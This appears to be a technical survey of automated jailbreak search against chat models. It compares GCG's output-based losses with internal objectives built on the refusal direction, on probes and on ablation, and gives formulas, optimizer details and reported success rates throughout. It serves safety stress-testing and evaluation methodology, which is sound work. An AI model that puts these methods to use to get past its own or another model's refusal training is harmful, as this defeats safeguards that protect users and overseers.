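# Adversarial prompt search: optimizing against a model's hidden activations compared with optimizing for its output text

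## What adversarial prompt search is and how two attacks can differ

Adversarial prompt search is automated search for input text that makes a language model behave against its training. For example, developers train chat models to decline certain requests. A search program tries thousands of small changes to the wording around such a request, keeps the changes that bring the model closer to answering, and repeats. Safety researchers use this kind of search to stress-test the training. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from 2023, appends a string of tokens called the suffix to the request and improves the suffix by swapping one token at a time.

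An adversarial prompt search needs a score to rank candidate prompts. GCG bases the score on the model's output, using the probability that the reply starts with a chosen compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is". Some later methods base it on the model's hidden activations, the intermediate values the model computes while producing a reply. The question is whether these activations guide the search better than the output text does.

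### From text to refusal

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, the token's activation, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Each layer adds to it twice:

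$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention term (Attn) brings in information from the tokens up to position $i$. The second term, a small neural network (MLP), works on position $i$ alone. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

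A gradient gives, for each input value, the rate at which a number computed at the end of the model would rise or fall if that value changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, the billions of parameters that stay fixed once training ends. Prompt search uses them to change the input instead. Because a prompt can contain the token "garden" or "gardens" but nothing in between, the gradient is only a rough guide to which token swaps are worth trying.

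Models learn to refuse late in training. A model first learns to continue text of every kind, including unwanted kinds. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good replies and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes both techniques as ways to curb undesirable output. The same layers compute answers and refusals, with no separate filter inside the model, and a different wording can change which one the model produces. NIST calls a prompt intended to get around such restrictions a jailbreak.

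### The search as a minimization

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a paper on an open-source toolkit for searches of this kind, state the problem in one line:

$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(p_i \oplus t \oplus s_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $t$ is the text being optimized. The request $p_i$ comes before $t$, any remaining text $s_i$ comes after it, and $\oplus$ joins strings together. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares the model's response with the target $y_i$, for example a compliant opening. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the strings that the rules allow, such as all sequences of twenty ordinary tokens. With $N=1$ the search tailors a suffix to one request, and with a larger $N$ it looks for one suffix that works for several. The search can't test every string in $\mathcal{T}$, since a vocabulary of 100,000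 tokens gives $10^{100}$ suffixes of length twenty, so success depends heavily on how well the loss guides the search.

An output objective is a loss computed from the model's predicted text. The standard one is $-\log p(y \mid \text{prompt})$, where $y$ is the target string. An internal objective is a loss computed from activations, attention weights, or a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. A simple version is $h \cdot \hat{r}$, where $h$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt and $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction. The refusal direction is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless ones, scaled to length one. Lowering this loss reduces the activation's component along that direction.

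Suppose a developer has trained a model to decline questions about cheese. Suffix A gives the opening "Sure, here is" a probability of 2%, a loss of $-\ln 0.02 \approx 3.9$, and leaves a reading of 6 along the refusal direction. Suffix B gives the opening a probability of only 0.5%, a loss of 5.3, but lowers the reading to 2. A search with the output objective keeps A, while one with the internal objective keeps B, and the two then explore different regions of text. Neither the loss nor the reading measures how often the model answers questions about cheese, so someone has to generate the replies and judge them.

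### The other things that vary

Besides its objective, an attack has an optimizer (the algorithm that proposes and selects candidates), a starting text, a target string, a computing budget, and a judge (the rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as a success). Published attacks often change several of these at once.

Suppose a laboratory tests two attacks on 100 requests. Its old attack uses an output objective, starts from a row of meaningless characters and works on 30 requests. Its new attack uses an internal objective, starts from a sentence that a person wrote and works on 60. The laboratory announces that internal objectives double the success rate, but these two results can't show whether the objective or the starting text caused the improvement. To find out, it would also need to test the old objective with the new start and the new objective with the old start. If the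 first combination worked on 58 requests and the second on 31, the new start would account for nearly all the improvement. If those results were reversed, the new objective would account for it, and the announcement would be right. If both combinations worked on 30, the improvement would require both changes.

Ben-Tov and Sharif took a hand-written prompt layout from earlier work, tested it on Gemma-3-12B-it, an open model from Google, and scored the replies to 100 requests that the search had not used. An unoptimized suffix of twenty exclamation marks scored 2% without the layout and 72% inside it. Tuning a suffix for a single request inside the layout added at most about six points. If a paper had introduced the layout and a new objective together, it could have reported a gain of more than 70 points and credited all of it to the objective.

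Smaller choices also matter, even when the loss function doesn't change. In the same experiments, a hand-written starting text more than doubled the median score of the plain recipe, though results varied more from run to run. A target string taken from a copy of the model with its refusals removed raised the median by more than half.

Attacks can also differ in how much computation they use. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, count 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) for one GCG attack at its default settings. For PAIR, in which one language model rewrites prompts aimed at another, they count about 60,000, excluding the judging. A comparison at default settings therefore gives GCG more than four times as much computation.

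Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored GCG attacks on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with two judges. The first counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which gave a success rate of 93.3%. The second, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply was harmful, which gave 62.6%. If a new attack were scored by the first judge and an identical old attack by the second, the new one would seem better by about 30 points.

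An attack's measured success rate can vary widely even when the attack and the judge stay the same. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied only details that papers seldom report: the template that wraps the user's text, the filter that excludes forbidden tokens, and the numerical precision of the weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, lowered it to 47%. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. A five-point lead on a test set of that size therefore does not show that one objective beats another, even when everything else is the same.

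### What access each objective needs

The choice of objective also depends on what the tester can see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access, which includes weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box access covers many levels in between, and the one that matters most here is access to output probabilities.

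| Access | What the tester obtains | Objectives it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's replies | A judge's score of the reply |
| Output probabilities | Replies, plus probabilities for some or all reply tokens | The above, and the probability of a target string or of its first token |
| White-box | Everything the model computes, including gradients | All output objectives and all internal objectives |

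The middle row combines two different cases. The standard output objective needs the probability of every token in the target string, given the tokens before it. If a service reports probabilities only for the first token of its reply, an attack can instead use a cruder loss on that token.

An internal objective does not need gradients. In the toolkit of Ben-Tov and Sharif, an optimizer that proposes random swaps can work with a loss on activations. It does need the activations, and none of the hosted services in the toolkit's catalogue returns them, so anyone who wants to use an internal objective against a closed model must run the search on an open model and hope that the suffix also works on the closed one. Auditors may instead have what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets them run any process on the model through an interface but not copy its weights. That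 would be enough for an internal objective. Comparing an internal attack that has white-box access with an attack that has only text would show the value of access, but not whether the internal objective is better.

### Why an internal signal might help, and why it might not

The case for internal objectives starts from evidence that refusal has a simple internal cause. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depends on a single direction in the model's activations. Removing this direction while the models ran largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga. They also tested one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with a random suffix and with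 the adversarial one. The activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction in the first two conditions, but with the adversarial suffix the alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests. If a working suffix has this effect, it seems sensible to search directly for suffixes that produce it.

The other half of the case is that the usual output objective aims at the wrong thing. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write down what an attacker really wants. Let $\mathcal{Y}_x$ be the set of all replies that a judge would count as harmful answers to request $x$. The ideal search over prompts $\theta$ then minimizes

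$$-\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} p(y \mid \theta).$$

Nobody can compute this, since $\mathcal{Y}_x$ contains too many replies. Attacks instead use a single target string $y_p$ in place of the whole set, and the loss becomes $-\log p(y_p \mid \theta)$. But a reply can open with the target string and then stop early or drift into something useless. Zhu and colleagues labelled by hand the replies to 800 GCG attacks on four models. As the final loss fell, refusals became rarer, but the failure rate stayed above 80% because incomplete and off-target replies took their place. Success hardly improved even when they forced the loss to zero by writing the target string into the start of the reply themselves.

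This is a good argument against a fixed target string but a weaker one for internal objectives, because one can also choose a better target string. Zhu and colleagues did so by choosing openings that suit each model and tend to lead to full answers, and their objective still uses only output probabilities. For GCG on Llama-3, their introduction reports a rise in attack success rate from 16% to 70%. Their abstract credits the new openings alone with a rise from 14% to 80%, but the introduction reports 80% only when the search also rewrites the whole prompt instead of a suffix. Either way, GCG with its original target string is a weak baseline for judging an internal objective.

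An output objective also uses information about the model's internals, because its gradient passes back through every layer. It already favors a token swap that weakens the refusal direction if the swap makes a compliant opening more likely. An activation objective probably helps mainly when that opening is so improbable that changes in its probability guide the search poorly, but the activations have already begun to shift.

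The most serious doubt is that an internal measurement is also only a proxy for getting an answer. A suffix might lower $h \cdot \hat{r}$ by garbling the request until no harmful content remains to refuse, and the reply would then be harmless. Finding text that lowers $h \cdot \hat{r}$ also differs from removing the direction from the activations. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer and position and left the request unchanged, whereas a suffix can act only through the words it adds and may disturb much else in the activations.

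It is also unclear what the reading measures. Arditi and colleagues concede that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or might have no simple meaning, and that their analysis of suffixes covers a single example. They also note that Zou and colleagues earlier found that adversarial suffixes left the model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged, and they contrast this with their own result for refusal. If both findings hold, a search that lowers a harmfulness reading changes something that successful suffixes leave largely unchanged.

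## Set up the output-based baseline: greedy coordinate gradient

Testing whether an internal objective improves adversarial prompt search requires an output objective for comparison. The usual choice is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) with the loss from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). That paper's target string makes a weak baseline, so a comparison in 2026 should start from one of the later fixes, which don't use the model's activations.

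### How GCG works

If the request is for a lemon cake recipe, GCG's target string might be "Sure, here is a recipe for lemon cake". Zou and colleagues found that the target should repeat the request. If the target is only "Sure", a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also produce it. They don't specify the rest of the reply because they expect a model that has begun to comply to continue.

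Let $x_{1:n}$ be the tokens of the prompt, suffix included, and let $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ be the $H$ tokens of the target. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1}).$$

To compute the loss, GCG places the target after the prompt, runs the model once, and reads the probability of each target token given everything before it. For the two-token target "Good morning", if the model gives "Good" a probability of 0.5 and "morning" a probability of 0.25 after "Good", the whole target has a probability of 0.125. The loss is $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.25 = 0.69 + 1.39 \approx 2.08$. Some later papers divide by the number of tokens, which gives 1.04. Dividing doesn't change the ranking of suffixes for one target, but it matters when comparing losses for targets of different lengths.

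Next, GCG estimates which token swaps might lower the loss. It represents the token at position $i$ as a one-hot vector $e_{x_i}$, with one entry per vocabulary token, equal to 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. One backward pass yields the gradient $g = \nabla_{e_{x_i}} \mathcal{L}$ at every suffix position, with one number for each possible token. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ should change the loss by roughly $g_b - g_a$.

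This estimate is often wrong. Suppose position 3 holds "lamp", with a gradient of 0.2, and "river" has a gradient of −1.1. Swapping in "river" has an estimated effect of lowering the loss by 1.3, from 2.08 to 0.78, but the actual loss might be 2.3. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient at each position.

For a 20-token suffix, the shortlist contains 5,120 possible swaps. GCG draws 512 at random, applies each one separately to the current suffix, and runs the model on all 512 results to get their true losses. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix. The published algorithm does not check whether its loss is lower than that of the suffix it replaces, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

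Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an older method that picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. They used both methods to try to make Llama-2-7B-Chat produce exact strings, with the same loss and 512 candidates per step. AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of the strings and GCG on 57%. The optimizers differed only in how they chose positions, so that difference accounts for the whole gain.

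A standard run evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, which takes 256,000 forward passes, plus 500 forward and backward passes for the gradients. GCG can also optimize one suffix for several requests by summing their losses. Each candidate then needs a forward pass for every request, so 25 requests could take up to 6.4 million passes. The actual number is smaller because GCG adds a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones.

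None of these passes generates a reply, so checking whether an attack worked has to be done afterwards. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) used the lenient rule of Zou and colleagues, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrases. Even an empty reply could pass, so the early success rates may be too high.

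### Faults of the target string

The model may be unlikely to write the target on its own. Llama-3 usually opens a helpful reply with "Here", so when the target starts with "Sure", the search has to make the model produce a word it rarely uses. Zhu and colleagues changed "Sure, here" to "Here" in the targets and reran GCG on Llama-3. The final losses fell and the success rates rose, although the new targets were no more harmful than the old ones.

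A lower loss also does not always mean a better attack. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps and measured each one's success rate. The suffix with the highest success rate did not have the lowest loss, either at the last step or over the whole run. They attribute this to "token shift", meaning that the loss sums over all the target's tokens although the first few largely determine whether the model complies or refuses.

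For example, suppose the target has four tokens. Suffix A gives the first token a probability of 5% and each of the others 95%, for a loss of 3.15. Suffix B gives each token 45%, for a loss of 3.19. GCG chooses A because its loss is lower, but with A the model almost always starts its reply with another word, such as "Sorry". The high probabilities of the later tokens apply only if the first token is right. With B, the model produces the intended first token nearly half the time.

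Token shift can't explain every failure, because many replies begin with the target and then go wrong. Better optimization of a bad target helps only while refusals are the main obstacle. Zhu and colleagues doubled the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens, which gives the search more room to lower the loss. On Llama-2, where most failed attacks ended in a plain refusal, the success rate doubled from 13% to 26%. On Gemma-2, where only about 4% of attacks ended in a refusal and some 68% ended in an off-topic, vague or unrealistic reply, the success rate went from 11% to just under 10%.

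The third fault is that a rigid target shrinks the set of prompts that can succeed. Suppose one suffix makes a model open with "Here is a guide" and another makes it open with "Here is a comprehensive guide", and both replies then answer the request in full. If the target is the first opening, the second suffix gets a very high loss and GCG discards it. The same happens to a suffix that makes the model start directly with the first step of a cake recipe. The search can only find prompts that produce the target opening, and it may not be able to reach any.

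### Repairs that leave the activations alone

**Suppressing refusals.** Harmful answers vary widely, but refusals tend to use the same few phrases. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DSN}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{affirmative}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = -\sum_{r \in R} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \log\big(1 - q_{i+j}(r_j)\big).$$

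Here $R$ is a list of refusal phrases, $r_j$ is the $j$-th token of phrase $r$, and $q_{i+j}(r_j)$ is the probability the model gives that token when the phrase starts at position $i$ of the reply. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. A refusal token with a probability of 90% adds 2.30 to the loss, and one with 10% adds 0.11. Reversing the sign of the usual loss would not work, because the reversed term would fall without limit as the probability approached zero and would dominate the other term.

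To counter token shift, Zhou and colleagues also give the early target tokens more weight, from nearly 1 for the first token down to 0.5 for the last. Their printed formula multiplies each token's probability by its weight before taking the logarithm, which only adds a constant that is the same for every suffix. To affect the search, the weights would have to multiply the log-probabilities. The code probably does this, since Zhou and colleagues report gains over GCG even at $\alpha = 0$, where only the reweighting is left.

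They tested the full loss on five open models with AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG, and judged the results with a HarmBench classifier trained to recognize harmful replies. The success rate rose on every model, by about 12 percentage points on average. It rose from 40% to 61% on Llama-3.1-8B but only from 59% to 62% on Llama-3-8B. The extra term lengthened a run only slightly, from 60.4 hours to 60.9. This loss is the output-side counterpart of lowering the reading along the refusal direction, and it needs no activations.

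**Choosing better openings.** AdvPrefix, the method of Zhu and colleagues, replaces the single target with a set $\mathcal{Y}_p$ of acceptable openings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AdvPrefix}} = -\log \sum_{y_p \in \mathcal{Y}_p} p(y_p \mid \theta).$$

If two openings have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the loss is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$. The search can lower it by raising either probability. Summing a separate loss for each opening would give 3.91 and push the search to make both openings likely, which is harder and unnecessary.

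The openings come from versions of open models that other people had retrained to stop refusing. Zhu and colleagues put each opening at the start of the target model's reply, let the model complete it 25 times, and had a judge count the harmful completions. They then weighed this count against the opening's initial loss. Longer openings tend to give better answers but start with a higher loss, so the two criteria conflict.

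For GCG with a 20-token suffix, the average success rate over four models rose from about 13% with the original target to 41% with one chosen opening and 45% with four. Most of the benefit comes from picking a good opening. Allowing four adds little except on Llama-3.1, where it raised the rate from 45% to 60%. GCG's token-swapping stayed the same, so this is the clearest published evidence that the 2023 target limits GCG's success rate. One weakness is that the same judge helped choose the openings and scored the attacks, though Zhu and colleagues found similar relative gains with three other judges.

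*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces I-GCG, which changes the target, the optimizer and the starting point. In the target, the model describes its own output as harmful before it begins to answer. Each update merges several of the best single-token swaps, and the search starts from a suffix that already works on an easy request.

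**Resampling the target.** Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, take the target from the model's own replies and replace it as the search goes on. In each round they sample 30 replies to the request with the current suffix attached, and up to 100 if none of the first ones will do. They throw out repetitive or empty text, drop replies below a harmfulness threshold, and rank the rest on harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal. The first 20 tokens of the best reply become the target $r_m$ for round $m$, and the search takes up to ten steps to lower

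$$\mathcal{L}(S; r_m) = -\frac{1}{|r_m|} \sum_{j} \log p(r_{m,j} \mid P \oplus S,\, r_{m,<j}),$$

where $P$ is the request and $S$ the suffix. An optional extra term keeps the suffix fluent. Then the next round samples again.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to decline requests for bedtime stories. With the current suffix, 29 of 30 sampled replies decline and one begins "Once there was a fox". Those words become the optimization target. The model already produces them sometimes, so they start with a much lower loss than a stock phrase it never uses.

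Xiu and colleagues compared their attack with GCG, I-GCG, AdvPrefix and COLD-Attack, which treats the suffix as a table of continuous numbers and adjusts it by gradient steps. They ran every method for 300 steps on 100 AdvBench requests and four models. Their attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests on each model. I-GCG, the next best, averaged 53% and ranged from 89% on Vicuna to 15% on Llama-3. Plain GCG reached 42% on Llama-3.

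These figures don't show how much the resampled target contributes. By default the attack also uses a COLD-style optimizer instead of token swaps, and it can lengthen the suffix when progress stalls. The same GPT-4o scorer, with the same instructions, picks the targets and judges the final replies, so the search gets feedback from the scorer that evaluates it, while the older attacks don't. A request also counts as broken if the scorer judges any reply generated for evaluation during the attack a success, which favors a method that samples a new reply every round.

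The 300-step limit gave AdvPrefix less than a third of its default 1,000 steps. On the other hand, the new attack was faster than GCG on Llama-3, taking 3.7 hours against 16.1. Xiu and colleagues also report a 100% success rate on 40 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, but that test had no limit on the number of rounds, and the hardest request took 926.

**Maximizing judged harmfulness.** Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, drop the target string and aim for any reply that a safety classifier labels unsafe. The search should maximize $S(L(p_0 \oplus \delta))$ over suffixes $\delta$ to the request $p_0$, where $L(p)$ is the model's reply to prompt $p$ and $S$ is now the classifier's estimate that a reply is unsafe. The reply consists of discrete tokens, so no gradient passes from the classifier back to the suffix. They therefore split the problem into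 two parts and alternate between them.

They first edit the reply itself. They represent it as a table of logits $z$ and adjust the table to minimize

$$-\log S(z) + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{emb}(z_0), \mathrm{emb}(z))\big),$$

where $z_0$ is the model's current reply and the cosine term, computed on embeddings (numerical summaries of the text), keeps the edited reply close to it in meaning. After translating the edit from the classifier's vocabulary to the model's, they adjust the suffix so that the model's own logits move toward the edited ones:

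$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{MSE}\big(z_{L(p_0 \oplus \delta)},\, z_r\big).$$

MSE is the mean squared difference and $z_r$ is the edited reply in the model's vocabulary. The search therefore optimizes toward a target reply, but the target is temporary because the classifier's gradient keeps changing it. This is still an output objective, since the loss uses the target model's logits and none of its hidden activations.

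Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two parts in turn also solves the original problem. The proof assumes that text is continuous and that some prompt can produce the reply. The algorithm replaces the second assumption with the cosine penalty, which encourages such replies but doesn't guarantee them, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

In those experiments the attack averaged a 97% success rate on AdvBench across five models and two judges, with 100 steps per request. AdvPrefix averaged 28% with the same number of steps. When Huang and colleagues ran AdvPrefix at its default settings, it rose to 74%, which narrowed the gap to 23 points. One of the two judges, GPTFuzzer, was also the classifier that guided the search. With three outside judges, the attack's success rate on Llama-3 was 82% under GPT-4o, 64% under Claude and 56% under Gemini. It still beat GCG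 and AdvPrefix under all three.

This attack also replaces GCG's token swaps with gradient steps on a continuous suffix, so the comparison cannot show whether a difference in results comes from the objective or the optimizer. The comparison also does not independently confirm the results of Xiu and colleagues, because the two teams share several members.

### The baseline for a 2026 comparison

GCG with its 2023 loss remains common. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026) presents it as the representative token-level attack. That is a reasonable description of the field's history, but this version of GCG is a poor baseline for judging an internal objective. If a new attack guided by activations raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 13% to 55%, it would only match the gain that Zhu and colleagues obtained by changing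 the target string alone. The new result would show that the old target was bad, which was already known in 2024, but not whether using activations helps.

The repaired baseline also needs enough steps. Three teams have compared GCG's original target with the openings of AdvPrefix on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using AdvBench requests:

| Steps | Tested by | Judge | Original target | Chosen openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
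| 100 | Huang and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 24% | 17% |
| 300 | Xiu and colleagues | GPT-4o, five-part score | 42% | 25% |
| Each method's default | Huang and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 41% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B with instructions | 13% | 55% |

The chosen openings do worse in the short runs and clearly better in the long ones. The judges differ from row to row, but the two rows from Huang and colleagues share a judge and show the same reversal. This is likely because openings that lead to full answers are often longer and start with a higher loss, so the search needs more steps to make them probable. The default settings also favor AdvPrefix, which gets 1,000 steps, while GCG's standard run has 500. Even so, a paper that gives every method 100 steps could report that its internal objective beats a "repaired" baseline that needs more steps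 to work.

The choice of repaired objective depends on the claim being tested. To test whether activations guide the search better than output probabilities, a tester should keep GCG's token swaps and change only the loss. The losses of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues both fit into GCG without other changes. Another option is to take targets from a copy of the model with its refusals removed, as Ben-Tov and Sharif tried. The tester should include the compute used to find the openings in the total budget, since each candidate opening requires scoring 25 completions.

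A claim that an internal attack is the strongest available requires comparing it with stronger baselines, the attacks of Xiu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues. Those attacks have reported success rates of 97% or more, so an internal attack has almost no room to improve on them when tested on the same small open models under the same judges. To show an advantage, it would have to succeed with less computation, get more useful answers under stricter judges, or find suffixes that work better on other requests and models.

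## Define the internal objective: refusal direction, probe or attention

A search can replace GCG's target-string loss with an internal objective while keeping GCG's token swaps and candidate selection. Published attacks use three kinds of internal objective, based on the component of an activation along the refusal direction, the output of a probe, or the attention weights or outputs of particular attention heads. Each kind has several versions, and two versions with nearly identical definitions can lead the search to different text.

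### The refusal direction and its removal

Arditi and colleagues compute the refusal direction from two sets of 128 requests, one harmful and one harmless. A chat model wraps each request in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. By the time the model processes these tokens it has read the whole request, so they record the activations there. For each layer $l$ and each of these positions $i$ they compute

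$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

Suppose the model that declines questions about cheese had activations of only two numbers. Two questions about cheese give the activations (1, 0) and (3, 2), and two questions about bread give (−3, 1) and (−1, 1). The averages are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), their difference is (4, 0), and scaling it to length one gives $\hat r = (1, 0)$. The first number separates the two topics. The second entry of $\hat r$ is zero because the second number, though it varies between questions, has the same average for both topics.

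A model with 32 layers and five template tokens gives 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues test each candidate on 32 more harmful requests and 32 more harmless ones, then choose one by its effect on the model's behavior, because a large gap between the averages is not enough. Removing the direction has to stop refusals of harmful requests, adding it has to cause refusals of harmless ones, and the model's other behavior should change as little as possible.

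Ablation removes the component along $\hat r$ from an activation $x$:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

In the example, (2, 1) becomes (0, 1). Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and every token, so the model can never represent the direction. To induce refusal, they add the unscaled vector $r$ to the activations of one layer. They also show that the ablation is equivalent to permanently removing $\hat r$ from every weight matrix that writes into the activations.

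After this edit, scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics tests barely changed for most of the models. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently. The effect on refusals depended on the model family and the system message. The table compares the edit's attack success rates on 159 HarmBench test requests with those of GCG using a separate suffix for each request.

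| Model | Direction removed, default system message | Direction removed, no system message | GCG, default system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |

With the system message in place, GCG, which optimizes for output text, beat ablation of the refusal direction $\hat r$ on all three Llama-2 models. The comparison isn't quite fair, since GCG tailors its text to each request and the ablation is one edit for all of them. Still, a prompt can get answers where removing the direction does not, so a search that only reduces the activation along $\hat r$ may miss part of what makes a suffix work.

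### Projection losses

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, put the refusal direction into GCG in five ways. Two of them read a single activation $h$, at one layer and one token, and differ only in a square:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{squared}} = (h \cdot \hat r)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{signed}} = h \cdot \hat r.$$

Suppose the search starts from the activation (2, 1) and tests two token swaps. Swap A moves the activation to (0.5, 1) and swap B moves it to (−1, 1). The last column gives the loss of a probe, discussed below.

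| Suffix | Activation | Squared projection | Signed projection | Probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2.13 |
| A | (0.5, 1) | **0.25** | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 1 | **−1** | **0.31** |

A search with the squared projection keeps suffix A, and a search with the signed projection keeps suffix B, so the two searches continue from different suffixes.

Questions about bread, which this model answers, average −2 along the direction. A is still on the cheese side of the midpoint between the two topics, and B has crossed it. The squared loss targets zero because ablation sets the component to zero, but requests that the model answers don't necessarily have a component of zero. The signed loss keeps falling as the component goes to −10 or −50, far beyond anything an ordinary request produces, and nobody knows whether the direction still relates to refusal at those values.

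The gradient of the squared loss equals the gradient of the signed loss multiplied by $2(h \cdot \hat r)$. At first, while the reading $h \cdot \hat r$ is positive, this factor scales every entry without changing their order, so GCG draws its swaps from the same 256 tokens per position under either loss. The two searches diverge only when GCG uses the true losses to choose between candidates. Once the reading turns negative, so does the factor, and the squared loss begins to favor tokens that push the reading back up.

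Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, use a loss that covers the ground between these two. Their method, Subspace Rerouting, also keeps GCG's style of search. Let $h_*$ be the activation for the request without a useful suffix. The loss sets a target for the reading at each chosen layer $k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{steer}} = \sum_k \alpha_k \big|\,(1+a_k)\,(h_*^{(k)} \cdot \hat r^{(k)}) - h^{(k)} \cdot \hat r^{(k)}\,\big|^2.$$

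The weights $\alpha_k$ balance the layers, and $a_k$ sets how far to move the projection. With $a = -1$, the target is zero and the formula reduces to the squared projection. With $a = -1.5$, the target in the example is −1, so B gets a loss of 0 and A a loss of 2.25. The user has to choose $a$, but the search then has a definite stopping point.

None of these formulas uses the second number. A swap that produced (−1, 40) would tie with B, even though the activation has changed enormously and the model may no longer represent a question about cheese. Winninger and colleagues add a term that penalizes changes in the rest of the activation, but report that it contributed little in their experiments.

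### Probe losses, and why they nearly coincide with a direction

A linear probe multiplies the activation by a weight vector $w$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$. Winninger and colleagues train one probe per layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their training data are harmful requests paired with versions whose wording they changed just enough to make them harmless. With $p_k$ as the probability that the request is harmful, the loss is

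$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = -\sum_k \alpha_k \log\big(1 - p_k\big), \qquad p_k = \sigma(w_k \cdot h^{(k)} + b_k).$$

(Their text describes $p_k$ as the probability of the harmless class, but with that reading the printed formula would drive the search the wrong way.)

For a single layer, ranking candidates by the probe loss is the same as ranking them by $w \cdot h$, because $-\log(1-\sigma(z)) = \log(1+e^z)$ always rises with $z$ and $b$ is the same for every suffix. If $w$ points along $\hat r$, this matches the ranking by signed projection. B also comes first in the table's last column, which uses $w = (1,0)$ and $b = 0$.

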